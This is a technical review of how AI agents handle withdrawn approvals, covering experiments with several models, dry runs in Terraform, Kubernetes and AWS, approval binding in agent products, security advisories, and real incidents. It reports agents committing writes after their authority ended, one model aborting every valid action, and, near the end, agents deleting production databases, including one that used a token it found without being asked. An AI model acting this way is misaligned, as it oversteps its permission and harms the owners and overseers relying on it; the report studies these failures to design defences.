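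Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with the file deletion. They first added a check for other jobs that depend on the file. This worked if the new job had registered its dependency before the delete command started. If the registration and the command overlapped, the command could read the database as it was before the registration, and it deleted the file in all 100 trials. They fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first. The delete command then waited for the lock, ran a new query for dependencies, and found the new job every time. The fix added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion, but it works only if every program that can add a dependency takes the same lock.

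Someone also has to write the conditions correctly. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, developers wrote both the premises and the programs that checked them. The tests did not measure how accurately a language model would extract premises from a written policy. Lyu and colleagues recommend treating any premise from a model as untrusted until a program can test it.

### What agents do after a refusal

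A blocked agent may send the same request again. Zheng and colleagues varied the message that agents received after a guard stopped an unsafe action. In every case, repeating the action would still have been unsafe.

| What the agent learned | Agents that tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
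| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

The current record and the statement that a condition had failed each made a large difference. Naming the condition added less than the five points that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

A good message saves work and spares people repeated requests, but the guard would have blocked the retries anyway. A service can prevent an unauthorized effect even if the agent never understands why its request was wrong. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose permissions can be withdrawn, therefore scores decisions, attempted actions and committed effects separately.

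### What agents notice when authority changes

Santos-Grueiro studied both questions in his experiments on commit-time authorization. In the largest study of agent behavior, five models carried out 18 synthetic tasks that involved writing to local services. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each run, the owner of a relevant fact changed it, for instance by withdrawing the approval or editing the record.

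The agent received no signal, a factual notice, or a status tool it could check at any time. Each task ran with two changes, which gave 36 runs per model for each kind of signal. The table shows unauthorized completions, meaning runs in which the agent finished the task through an effect that was no longer authorized. The service did not recheck authority in these runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs that used the status tool after the change |
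|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The first column may overstate how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 cases, no ordinary read could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. An agent could have seen the other 14 changes by reading the record again. In those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol made 8 unauthorized completions, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable made 6 in the 11 cases with an answer.

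Fable's figures have smaller denominators because Anthropic's interface refused 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study. It classed them as cybersecurity requests, a category that also covers harmless security work. The interface rejected every run of three tasks and no runs of six others, so the answered runs are a skewed sample, and comparing Fable directly with the other models would be misleading.

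Notices almost eliminated unauthorized completions for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, but helped Gemma less. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions, it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change and the notice came before any write. In those pairs, unauthorized completions fell for every model, for example from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs and from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34.

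The status tool most helped the model that used it regularly. GPT-5.6 Sol consulted it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet consulted it in 12 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 30 to 22. Qwen never consulted it after the change and did no better than without it. The agents in the prediction experiments also ignored an optional world model. A company that wants an agent to know about a withdrawn approval should send it a notice rather than rely on it to check.

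These results may be better than a company would see in practice, because the instructions stated the authorization rule and the notices were clear. Each task ran only once under each condition.

In a simpler test, the program told the model whether its prepared action was still valid, and the model could only commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid actions. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was that it needed to check again, which the test didn't allow. Sonnet committed none of the invalid actions and 22 of the 54 valid ones. A low rate of unauthorized actions can therefore mean that a model is careful or that it refuses most work. The test doesn't show how those models would behave if they could check again.

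### Tasks that succeed without permission

An evaluation of only the finished task can miss the loss of authority. Santos-Grueiro showed this with an address change, a return and a cancellation from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a shop's database.

He added a permission that the account holder could withdraw, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Without a check at the time of the write, Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorized change in all three runs, and Qwen made it in one. The benchmark's official scorer gave full credit to all 13 runs, because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

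The original tasks have no such permission, so this isn't an error in the scorer, but a high success rate on this kind of benchmark doesn't show whether the agent was still allowed to act. The service blocked all the unauthorized changes when it checked the permission as part of each write, and no agent made the change after querying the permission's status and learning that it was gone.

The coding tasks lasted longer and gave agents a permitted alternative. Agents running on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, fixed two past bugs in a Python library, tested the code and published it. The owner separately approved publishing to production and to staging, where developers try out software before release. Agents had instructions to use staging if they lost approval for production.

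In some runs, the owner withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. The table combines the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, with 12 runs in each row.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval still in force, service checks it | 12 authorized publications to production |
| Approval withdrawn silently, service checks only the state of the code repository | 12 unauthorized publications to production |
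| Approval withdrawn silently, service also checks the approval | 11 publications to staging, and 1 run that stopped |
| Approval withdrawn and the agent informed, service also checks the approval | 12 publications to staging |

The code passed its tests in every run, including the unauthorized ones. When approval was silently withdrawn, no agent checked its status before first trying to publish, even though the instructions named a command for this. The agents found the permitted route only after the service refused. Qwen and Gemma published in 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they never finished the work, so their results give little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

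In the service experiments, each model had 108 runs with a protected service and a changed fact. In 66 of them, no useful alternative was available and the right response was to stop. In the other 42, the agent could legitimately continue, for example by getting a fresh approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of these, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable did so in all 29 that its provider answered.

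### What the service enforces

Even an agent that always heeds notices can't respond to a withdrawal that comes after its last turn. This can happen in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. When the model requests a write, LangChain's approval feature pauses the agent until a person approves the write, then executes it without reading the approval or the record again. The model has no chance to intervene before the write executes.

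Santos-Grueiro had the five models run ticket tasks in which something changed during this interval. In the 23 runs that reached the change, LangChain executed all 28 pending writes without valid authority. In matching runs, he added an adapter that checked the evidence before the tool ran and a ticket service that checked it again during the write. The adapter refused all 28 writes. The integration added 187 lines of code and left LangChain unmodified.

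Across a larger set of ticket tasks, the protected system applied all 62 writes that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Some of those refusals followed harmless changes. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so even an edit to a field that the agent hadn't read invalidated the approval. ShiftGuard measured the same kind of unnecessary refusal for version guards.

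In one case, the model's own first write changed the ticket before its second could commit. Each model sent two writes together, and both were approved while the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected system refused the second. Whether that refusal was useful depends on what the approver meant. If she approved the two writes as a pair, she presumably expected the first one to happen.

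The choice of check matters more when approvals and records belong to separate services. Santos-Grueiro compared several methods by changing only the approval while the ticket stayed at version 7. The table shows three of these methods.

| Case | Version check at the ticket service | Recheck by the agent's software | Single-use reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Applied, authorized | Applied, authorized | Applied, authorized |
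| The approval ends before the recheck | Applied, unauthorized | Refused | Refused |
| The approval ends after the recheck | Applied, unauthorized | Applied, unauthorized | Refused |
| A fresh approval replaces the old one | Applied, authorized | Applied, authorized | Applied, authorized |

The version check misses both cases of lost approval because the ticket hasn't changed. The agent's software can detect an approval that has already ended, but not one that ends between its recheck and the write. With a reservation, the approval service checks its current records before it permits the write.

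Every withdrawal in this comparison came before the approval service issued the reservation. An issued reservation can remain valid after a later withdrawal until it expires, so the last column doesn't show instant revocation. The table is better read as a test of the protocol than as 300 independent observations of agents, because the models only copied a prepared request and every repetition of a case had the same outcome.

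Atomix controls when irreversible actions happen but leaves the application to decide whether they are permitted. When Santos-Grueiro ran ten publications through Atomix with checks on the resource but not on the approval, all ten went through, including six that lacked authority. When he added an authority check inside the final database write, the four authorized publications still went through and the service refused the other six. In two of those six, the approval had passed an earlier check but ended before the write.

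The protected runs had no unauthorized effects partly because of how the test was designed. In the service study, the program that labeled each effect used the same rule as the service that allowed or refused it. The experiments show that engineers can attach the check to existing software and that valid work continues, but they can't show that the rule includes every fact a real owner would care about.

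An authority check does not have to come from a separate product. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, selects a complete set of evidence and passes the request on for a final check. In 24 scripted runs on services that held all the relevant facts, a service that performed the full check itself was as safe as CommitGate, but CommitGate could refuse earlier and report which evidence was missing.

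### Checks that read outdated permissions

A check made during the write can still fail if it reads an old copy of the permission. When Zheng and colleagues gave their predicate guard a cached policy that refreshed only occasionally, the guard allowed every action whose permission had just ended, even though the service tested the correct condition during the write.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes the same failure in a system with two policy engines, one for file operations and one for a database. When permission was withdrawn normally, the two engines refused all 225 test calls. In the next test, the researchers let the system store the withdrawal but cut the connection that carried updates to the file engine. That engine allowed all 112 of its calls, and all of them took effect. The database engine had received the update and refused its 113 calls.

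Storing the withdrawal was therefore not enough to enforce it. The travel agency's "approval withdrawn" message should mean that the payment service has the new information, not just that the approval system has recorded the manager's decision. If the payment service can't confirm that its copy is current, it must either refuse valid refunds or risk issuing unauthorized ones.

### A disputed reimplementation

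In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers by main subject and found only two on check-use gaps. Rashidi also found that researchers almost never use a shared benchmark to compare methods for isolating agents and limiting their permissions.

Shu (2026) proposes a method called BSC-R in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*. It issues a single-use token for one exact action and a chosen set of facts about its authorization. At the time of the write, the service works out those facts again and refuses the action if they have changed or no longer authorize it.

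Shu compared BSC-R with other methods on 2,560 attack scenarios that came with CONTINUITY, a competing system that passes signed security information between an agent's components. The comparison included "CommitGuard-faithful", a reimplementation that Santos-Grueiro treats as a third-party version of his own method.

| Method | Attacks that led to an invalid effect | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
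| CONTINUITY | 0% | 100% |
| BSC-R | 25.000% | 100% |
| "CommitGuard-faithful" reimplementation | 44.531% | 100% |
| Check of the contract only | 93.750% | 100% |

Taken at face value, the result means commit-time authorization let through 1,140 of the 2,560 attacks. The reimplementation also failed every test of repeated requests and every test in which permission to release data was unclear.

In his reply, Santos-Grueiro says that the reimplementation uses a different policy and a different executing service from his. He adds that the attack suite tests further requirements, such as where data came from and how programs transformed it. His guarantee covers only the facts a policy declares, so a policy without those requirements would let the corresponding attacks through. The failures on repeated requests could have a similar cause, because his method prevents reuse only if the policy requires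 a permission that the service can use up.

Shu's own results support part of this reply. In an experiment Shu designed, BSC-R blocked all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. On the outside suite, it allowed a quarter of the attacks, and Shu attributes the failures to facts that BSC-R doesn't record. CONTINUITY's perfect score has a similar explanation, since the suite tests the requirements CONTINUITY was built to enforce.

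The reply does not show how CommitGate would perform on these attacks. Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY on 15 cases of his own, but he does not report running CommitGate on the 2,560 attacks with a policy that covers the additional requirements. Without that test, the 44.531% can't be treated as the failure rate of commit-time authorization, and there is no other measured rate to use instead.

Shu's paper also shows that a commit check can work as intended without reducing the success rate of attacks. In 2,847 AgentDojo runs with hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded in 1.616% of runs both with and without the check. The check tests whether an action still matches its authorization, so it can't stop a harmful action that the agent got authorized. A stricter set of rules cut the attackers' success rate to 0.105%, but the agents then completed 69.4% of their users' tasks instead of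 80.6%.

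## How dry runs work in infrastructure tools and agent products

Most of the guards in those experiments were prototypes, but engineers who manage servers have used dry runs for years, and the makers of their tools document what each dry run covers. Terraform predicts a set of changes, Kubernetes runs one request through nearly all of its checks, and Amazon's EC2 service checks only whether the caller has permission. Agent products more often ask a person to approve a command or an edit.

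### Terraform's plan and apply

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, lets engineers describe servers, networks and databases in text files called the configuration. It then creates, changes or deletes objects at a cloud company until they match the description. Terraform keeps its own record of these objects, called the state, and communicates with each cloud company through a plug-in called a provider.

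The plan command is Terraform's dry run. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current condition of existing objects, compares the configuration with the state, and proposes actions that would make the objects match the configuration. An engineer can skip the reading step to save time, but the plan may then be incomplete or wrong.

A plan can reveal effects that the edited text doesn't show. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, an engineer changes one value, a secret key used to generate a name. Terraform can't update the name in place, so the plan lists one object to destroy and one to create. The object here is only a random name, but the same warning for a database could prevent a serious loss.

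If the engineer doesn't save the plan, Terraform makes a new one when she later runs the apply command, then asks her to approve it. The new plan may differ from the one her team reviewed, so HashiCorp advises teams to check the final plan too.

If she does save the plan, Terraform later executes the operations in the file without prompting for confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing the file counts as approval, even if the plan deletes objects. Terraform doesn't check that anyone has read the plan, so a company that wants a manager's approval has to enforce it in the system that runs the apply command.

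Terraform rejects a saved plan as out of date if the plan's serial or lineage differs from that of the latest state snapshot, according to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. The serial is a number that rises with each new snapshot, and the lineage identifies the series of snapshots.

The serial works like the global-epoch guard in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, because one number covers every object in the state. If a colleague uses Terraform to relabel an unrelated database in the same state, the plan becomes stale. But if she changes the server directly on the cloud company's website, the serial stays the same and the plan passes. By default, Terraform also locks its state while it works, which keeps out other Terraform runs but doesn't lock the cloud company's objects.

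### Values that Terraform learns only during apply

Some values don't exist when Terraform makes the plan. A cloud provider chooses a new server's network address when it creates the server, so the plan marks the address as "known after apply". Any value in another object that depends on the address is also unknown.

HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a design document, states that planning predicts the "approximate effect" of a later apply. It describes how Terraform fills the gaps:

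1. During planning, the provider returns the values it can predict and marks the others as unknown.
2. During apply, once Terraform has updated the objects that a change depends on, it asks the provider to plan that change again with the real values.
3. Terraform compares the two plans. Every value in the first plan that was known must be identical in the second. An unknown value may become any value of the right type.
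4. The provider makes the change and returns the result, which must again match every known value.

A mismatch in step 3 stops the change before it happens. A mismatch in step 4 produces an error that HashiCorp calls "Provider produced inconsistent result", but only after the provider has sent its request to the cloud company. Providers built with Terraform's original development kit are exempt from some of these errors.

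According to the tutorial, the applied changes will match the ones a team approved. The design document shows that this guarantee covers only the listed actions and the known values. If an address is marked "known after apply", the approver accepts whatever address the cloud company chooses.

Unknown values can also make a plan list more changes than the apply makes. Spacelift's *Plan Shows Changes That Are Not Applied* (2024), a support note from a company that runs Terraform for its customers, describes a plan that listed four changes when the apply made only one. Terraform couldn't determine in advance whether the other three objects would need to change, so it included them in the plan.

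A program can check a saved plan against a policy and, for example, reject any plan that deletes a database. It can't check values that are still unknown. The saved plan also contains secrets in readable form, even those the engineer marked as sensitive, so a company that sends plans to an outside language model for review may disclose its passwords.

### Kubernetes server-side dry run

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across many machines. Its API server stores objects that describe what should run, and other programs start, stop or move the software to match. A server-side dry run takes a request through the usual stages but stops before storing the object. The documentation lists permission checks, admission checks, merging with the existing object, filling in default values, and validation. The server then returns the object it would have stored, or the error it would have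 given.

Admission checks can reject or alter a request, and some have side effects. A quota check, for instance, may deduct the requested amount from a team's remaining quota. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for dry runs, therefore required the built-in checks to recognize a dry run and leave such records unchanged.

A company can add its own checks to Kubernetes as separate services, called webhooks. The webhook's owner declares whether it has side effects and whether it suppresses them during a dry run. If a webhook doesn't support dry runs, the server rejects the dry-run request. Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no side effects, but the guarantee depends on these declarations, so a webhook with a wrong one could still send a message during a dry run.

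The returned object differs from the one a real request would create because the server generates some values each time, including unique identifiers, timestamps and the network addresses it assigns to services. The Kubernetes documentation also warns against relying on any field that an admission check fills in.

A Kubernetes dry run ends before the point where other programs would respond to the stored object. It can show that Kubernetes would accept a request to run the booking site, but not that the site would start. Outside programs may also have to clean up before an object can be deleted, and a dry run of the deletion doesn't show that work either.

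A dry run also evaluates each request separately. If a script creates an object and then updates it, a dry run of both requests returns a "not found" error for the update because the create request stored nothing.

In Kubernetes, a dry run requires the same permission as the real request, so a company can't use Kubernetes permissions to let an agent rehearse a change but not make it. To do that, it would have to put another program between the agent and the server, and give only that program the credentials.

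The older client-side dry run is much weaker. It only prints the object that the command-line tool would send, so the server runs none of its checks.

Kubernetes uses a separate guard to detect changes made between rehearsal and execution. Each object has a resourceVersion, which changes at every write. A client that replaces an object includes the version it read, and the server returns a "409 Conflict" error if the object has changed since. For a partial update, called a patch, the client can omit the version. A patch in the JSON Patch format can also include a test, such as "only if the current value is 3", which works as a predicate guard. Kubernetes doesn't link the real request to the earlier dry run, so the client has to include the version or the test in the real request.

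### The DryRun parameter at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. AWS's *IAM policies for Amazon EC2* explains that a request with the DryRun parameter runs the authorization check without carrying out the operation. An agent can use it to check whether it has permission to delete a server, without deleting the server. The response doesn't include the deletion's effects, such as which website would go offline.

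AWS's *dryRun* gives two possible responses, both of them errors. `DryRunOperation` means that the caller has permission, and `UnauthorizedOperation` means that it doesn't. Software that treats every error as a refusal would misread `DryRunOperation`.

A dry run's result may also reflect an old policy. AWS warns that permission changes can take several minutes to spread through its systems, and recommends waiting five minutes before testing them. An agent that tests its permission a minute after the manager withdraws it may still get `DryRunOperation`.

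The same parameter does more in some other AWS services. AWS's *Testing permissions* describes a dry run for the encryption key management service that also checks the request's parameters and reports whether the call would succeed. AWS added DryRun to Kinesis, a data streaming service, on 1 September 2026. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026) says it checks whether a request would succeed, and does so without reading or writing data. Engineers therefore have to look up what DryRun covers in each service.

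| | Terraform plan | Kubernetes server-side dry run | EC2 DryRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it evaluate? | The configuration, Terraform's state and the live objects that the provider can read | Permission, admission checks, merging, default values and validation for one request | Permission for one request |
| What does it skip? | The changes themselves and the values that the cloud company chooses later | Storage, and everything that other programs do afterward | The operation and its outcome |
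| Can the user save the result and execute it? | Yes, as a plan file | No, the client sends a new request | No, the client sends a new request |
| What if something changes before execution? | Terraform rejects a saved plan if its state has a new serial, but changes made outside Terraform don't raise the serial | The server rejects the request if it includes an outdated resourceVersion | AWS checks permission again, but nothing links the request to the dry run |

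### One change from plan to apply

Suppose the travel agency's booking site runs on one AWS server, and Terraform manages both the server and the record that points the site's web address to it. As in HashiCorp's tutorial, the configuration uses the newest Ubuntu image, the template for a server's disk.

1. **10:00.** An engineer saves a plan. Terraform has found a newer image, and it can't swap the image of an existing server, so the plan destroys the server and creates a new one. The new network address is unknown, and so is the new content of the web address record. The state has serial 12.
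2. **10:20.** The lead engineer reads the plan and approves it. The plan lists the server but not the files on its disk, so she may not realize that it will delete documents that customers have uploaded there.
3. **10:40.** The site is slow. A colleague moves the server to a larger machine through the AWS website. Terraform's state still records the small one, with serial 12.
4. **11:00.** The agency's automation applies the saved plan. The serial matches, so Terraform destroys the larger server and creates a small one, as the configuration specifies.
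5. **11:01.** AWS assigns the new server an address. Terraform plans the web address record again with this value, finds no conflict with the first plan, and updates the record.

Terraform has carried out the approved plan correctly, but the site is slow again and may have lost its customers' documents. A new plan at 11:00 would have shown the change from a large machine to a small one, but it wouldn't have listed the documents.

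If the colleague had made her change through Terraform, the serial would have risen to 13 and Terraform would have rejected the plan. For this reason, HashiCorp recommends preventing changes outside Terraform when a company applies plans without asking for confirmation. The provider makes only a "best effort" to detect outside changes. It can't read some values back from the cloud company, and it may not yet support newer features.

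Permissions can cause a different failure. If at 10:50 an administrator withdraws the automation's permission to create servers but leaves its permission to delete them, Terraform destroys the old server and then can't create the new one. An EC2 dry run of the creation request just before 11:00 could detect this if the new policy has taken effect by then, even though the dry run only checks permissions and doesn't predict what the request would do.

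### What an approval covers in agent products

Agent frameworks usually show the approver a tool's name and its arguments. This previews the command, but the consequences may depend on facts the command doesn't contain. The refund request "€180 on booking 310" looks the same whether or not the customer has already received €60.

Santos-Grueiro examined how agent products connect an approval to the action that they later execute. The findings apply to particular versions and may not hold for later ones:

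- LangChain's human-in-the-loop middleware (version 1.4.4) matches each decision to a pending call by its position in the list.
- The OpenHands SDK (1.47.0), a development kit for coding agents, executes every pending action once the user confirms.
- The OpenAI Agents SDK (0.23.1) looks up the decision when the tool is about to run, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.
- Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to its documentation, checks again where a file path leads when it opens the file.
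- The documentation of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't state what a one-time approval covers.

Matching decisions to calls by position works if the approval screen keeps the calls in order. Suppose an agent proposes a refund on booking 310 and then one on booking 311, but the company's approval screen sorts them by amount. The manager approves the first refund listed and rejects the second. If the screen returns her decisions in the displayed order, LangChain may apply each one to the wrong booking. A fingerprint of the arguments would reveal the mismatch, because the approved amount and booking would differ from those in the call.

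A fingerprint doesn't detect changes outside the call, such as a clerk's refund on the same booking, and neither do the hashes in Bindschaedler and colleagues' approval records. LangChain and OpenHands also don't reread the approval policy or outside records when the tool runs, so the payment service still needs a commit guard with all three products.

Claude Code's check covers one outside fact, which is the file a path leads to. A path can be a link that someone redirects after the user approves the action, so the agent could open a different file from the one the user had in mind. Rereading the path helps with this, but it doesn't address other facts, such as the contents of a script the user allowed the agent to run.

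Users can often also approve a class of actions in advance, with an option such as "Allow Always". Under commit-time authorization, such a rule is acceptable only if the product records its scope and the scope covers the operation's full input. For a rule that allows an agent to run a project's tests, the product would have to record the test program's name and also its arguments, folder and environment, which can all change what the program does.

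### Diffs and checkpoints in coding agents

When a coding agent edits a file, the product can show a diff, which lists the lines the edit adds and removes. If the product waits for approval before saving the file, the diff is an exact preview of the change to that file, as long as nobody else edits it in the meantime. If the user reviews the edit only after the agent saves it, other programs may already have used the new version. For example, a development server may restart with the new code as soon as the agent saves the file.

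An exact diff shows every edit to a program, but the reviewer has to infer how the program's behavior will change. If a diff changes `limit = 200` to `limit = 2000` in a booking site's code, for example, she has to work out that the site will then issue refunds of up to €2,000 without anyone's approval.

Diffs also miss effects outside the edited files. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Every one that let the language model act on its own gave it tools to run code as well as edit it. An agent with such tools can change a database or upload a file without either action appearing in the diff.

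A checkpoint is a snapshot of the project that the user can restore if an agent's edits turn out badly over several steps, instead of reversing each one by hand. Its coverage depends on how the product makes the copy. A product that saves only the files the agent changes through its editing tool may not be able to restore a file the agent deleted with a terminal command. Git's restore and reset commands left similar gaps in the Cordon trials.

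Restoring a checkpoint can also erase good work. If the user corrects a file after the checkpoint and then restores the whole project, her correction disappears along with the agent's mistakes. A checkpoint can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so it doesn't replace approval before those actions.

### Documented behavior and measured results

Documentation is good evidence of what a tool's makers intend and of the limits they know about. It can't show how often previews are right or how much harm they prevent, and it can fall behind the software. For example, under the Kubernetes design proposal, a dry run would leave unique identifiers empty, while the later reference only warns that they will probably differ from the real ones.

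Outsiders can compare the documentation with the code if the product is open source. Rombaut excluded Claude Code, Cursor and several other products because their makers hadn't published the relevant source code. For those products, users have to rely on the documentation or test the behavior themselves, and repeat the tests after updates.

Published studies of Terraform mostly measure whether language models can write a valid configuration. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) collected errors from scripts that a model wrote for 458 requests. The failed scripts had 2.46 errors on average, and one had 17. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) found that when Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 failed on complex tasks, it was mostly because they referred to objects they hadn't defined. GPT-5.4 also wrote circular configurations, in which an encryption key and a log each depended on the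 other. Terraform can detect these errors in the text before it makes any change.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) separates scripts that fail Terraform's validation, scripts that fail during planning, and scripts that break a policy. This matters because a configuration can be valid and produce a plan but still build the wrong thing. However, counting failed plans doesn't measure how well the successful ones predict the result.

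*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to live operations. Its researchers deployed real Terraform projects and then changed the infrastructure outside Terraform, which produced 372 cases where the configuration no longer matched. Agents tried to update the configuration, and the researchers counted an attempt as correct if Terraform's plan found no remaining differences from the live infrastructure. The experiment therefore can't measure how often the plan itself is wrong. For example, an incomplete repair could pass if the provider couldn't read a changed value.

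None of these four studies compares saved plans with what happened after they were applied. Such a comparison would need to record the values that were unknown at approval, the applies that failed partway, and the outages and data losses that followed an approved plan. Counting matching values would not be enough, because Terraform already raises an error when a known value changes.

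## Reported cases in which the executed action differed from the one checked

Security advisories and first-hand accounts of accidents describe actions that went beyond what someone had previewed or approved. At least one of four things failed in each case:

- **Prediction:** the expected outcome was wrong or had gone out of date.
- **Binding:** the system executed something other than the approved action.
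- **Authority:** nobody entitled to permit the action had done so, or the permission no longer held.
- **Isolation:** a rehearsal reached real systems.

### Approvals that did not match the action

A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw in a product and usually names the version that fixes it. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected concern OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on several connected machines. Two concern the coding tool Cursor, and two concern Claude Code.

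He set the selection rules before reading the advisories. The official text had to name a fixed version, an approval or standing rule, and a lasting effect that the approval or rule did not cover. The rules excluded command-parsing errors, forged approvals, approvals an agent granted itself, and actions that ran with no approval at all. He also left out four advisories that fit the rules only on a debatable reading. A language model independently applied the rules and agreed with him on 18 of the 21 inclusion decisions.

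In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval never covered what the product executed, and nothing changed between approval and execution. In the other five, something the approval depended on changed afterward, but the approval remained in effect. The 12 could be divided further based on how they were fixed.

| What went wrong | Advisories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The approval screen left out part of the command | 2 | A Cursor dialog showed a command but hid its arguments |
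| A saved approval recorded too little | 4 | In OpenClaw, "Allow Always" for one exact command also allowed the same program with other arguments |
| The product didn't confirm that the action was the approved one | 6 | A user approved one fixed revision of a plugin, and Claude Code used another |
| Something changed after the approval | 5 | A user approved an OpenClaw command that runs a script, and the script's contents changed before it ran |

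To prevent the 12 mismatches, the product had to compare the full action with the approval. The approval was still in force each time, so checking that again would not have helped. A dry run could have exposed the effect of the hidden arguments, but only if the product had rehearsed the complete command. If it had rehearsed only the approved command, the preview would have been accurate for that command but would not have shown the effect of the one it executed.

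In the case of the changed script, a dry run at approval would have reported the old script's effects. That might have made the approver more confident about a command that would do something else. OpenClaw's fix compares the script with a copy saved at approval.

Commit-time authorization, which requires a complete and current justification for the exact effect, would not have caught all 17 automatically. By Santos-Grueiro's count, 14 of the fixes check something that every such policy must cover. The other three check facts that the policy's author would have had to think of and list: the contents of a script, the program that a command name refers to, and the folder that a path leads to.

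OpenClaw could execute a queued action after its operator had tightened the policy that allowed it. The fixed version checks the policy when the central program delivers the action to another machine, but that machine executes it later, which leaves a smaller gap in which the policy could change.

The vendors classified four of the five cases that involved a change as CWE-367, MITRE's category for time-of-check to time-of-use race conditions. They classified none of the other 12 cases that way, so an engineer who looked only for races would miss most of these flaws.

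Software without a language model has had the same kind of problem. Jenkins, a program that automatically builds and tests other software, can require an administrator's approval for a script. In 2024, its security team disclosed that a user could rebuild an earlier run after an administrator had withdrawn approval for its script. When Santos-Grueiro ran the vendor's own test on the old and fixed versions, only the old one allowed the rebuild. The old version needed to check the permission again before rebuilding. A dry run would not have helped, since the script did what everyone expected.

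### Production data that agents deleted

A plan existed in one of the accidents, and it gave an early warning. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) is a first-person account of how Claude Code deleted a course platform that he managed with Terraform. The events took about an hour on the night of 26 February 2026:

1. Grigorev was moving a new website onto infrastructure that it would share with the course platform. He had recently changed computers and had left Terraform's state file on the old one.
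2. He let Claude Code run the plan and apply commands. Without the state file, Terraform treated all the infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. He noticed the long list of new objects and canceled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
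4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then said that it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's destroy command, because Terraform had created them. This sounded sensible to him, so he didn't stop it. The command ran without a confirmation step and deleted the live database, the network and the rest of the platform.

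The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings. Its automatic snapshots disappeared with it. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

The plan in the second step was wrong about the infrastructure, but it helped because a person saw that its list made no sense. Nobody reviewed a similar list before the destroy command ran. Terraform normally shows what it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation, and after the fourth step that list would have included the live database. A dry run would have exposed the mistake if someone other than the agent had read it.

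A saved plan could have prevented the deletion even if nobody had read it carefully. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it replaced the state file, Terraform should then have rejected the plan as stale, because the old file belonged to a different series of snapshots.

Grigorev had given the agent permission to clean up only the duplicates, but the command covered the live platform. He had not withdrawn that permission, so checking that it was still in force would have changed nothing. A useful second check would have compared the objects he had approved for cleanup with the objects the command covered.

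Afterward, he turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, so that an ordinary delete request fails even if the agent is wrong about what it is deleting. Because someone with the right credentials can still switch that protection off, he also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, moved the state file to shared storage, and set up separate backups with a daily test that one of them can be restored.

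Another deletion two months later involved no preview. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, some of which could not find the bookings of customers arriving to collect a car.

The hosting company, Railway, published its own report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to Abdelwahab, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and nobody had asked it to delete a database. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a request to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, more than the work required, so Railway's API accepted the request and deleted the volume at once.

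Railway already had two safeguards that could have helped, but neither applied to the request the agent sent. Its dashboard can collect proposed changes and show them for review before they take effect, and Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion.

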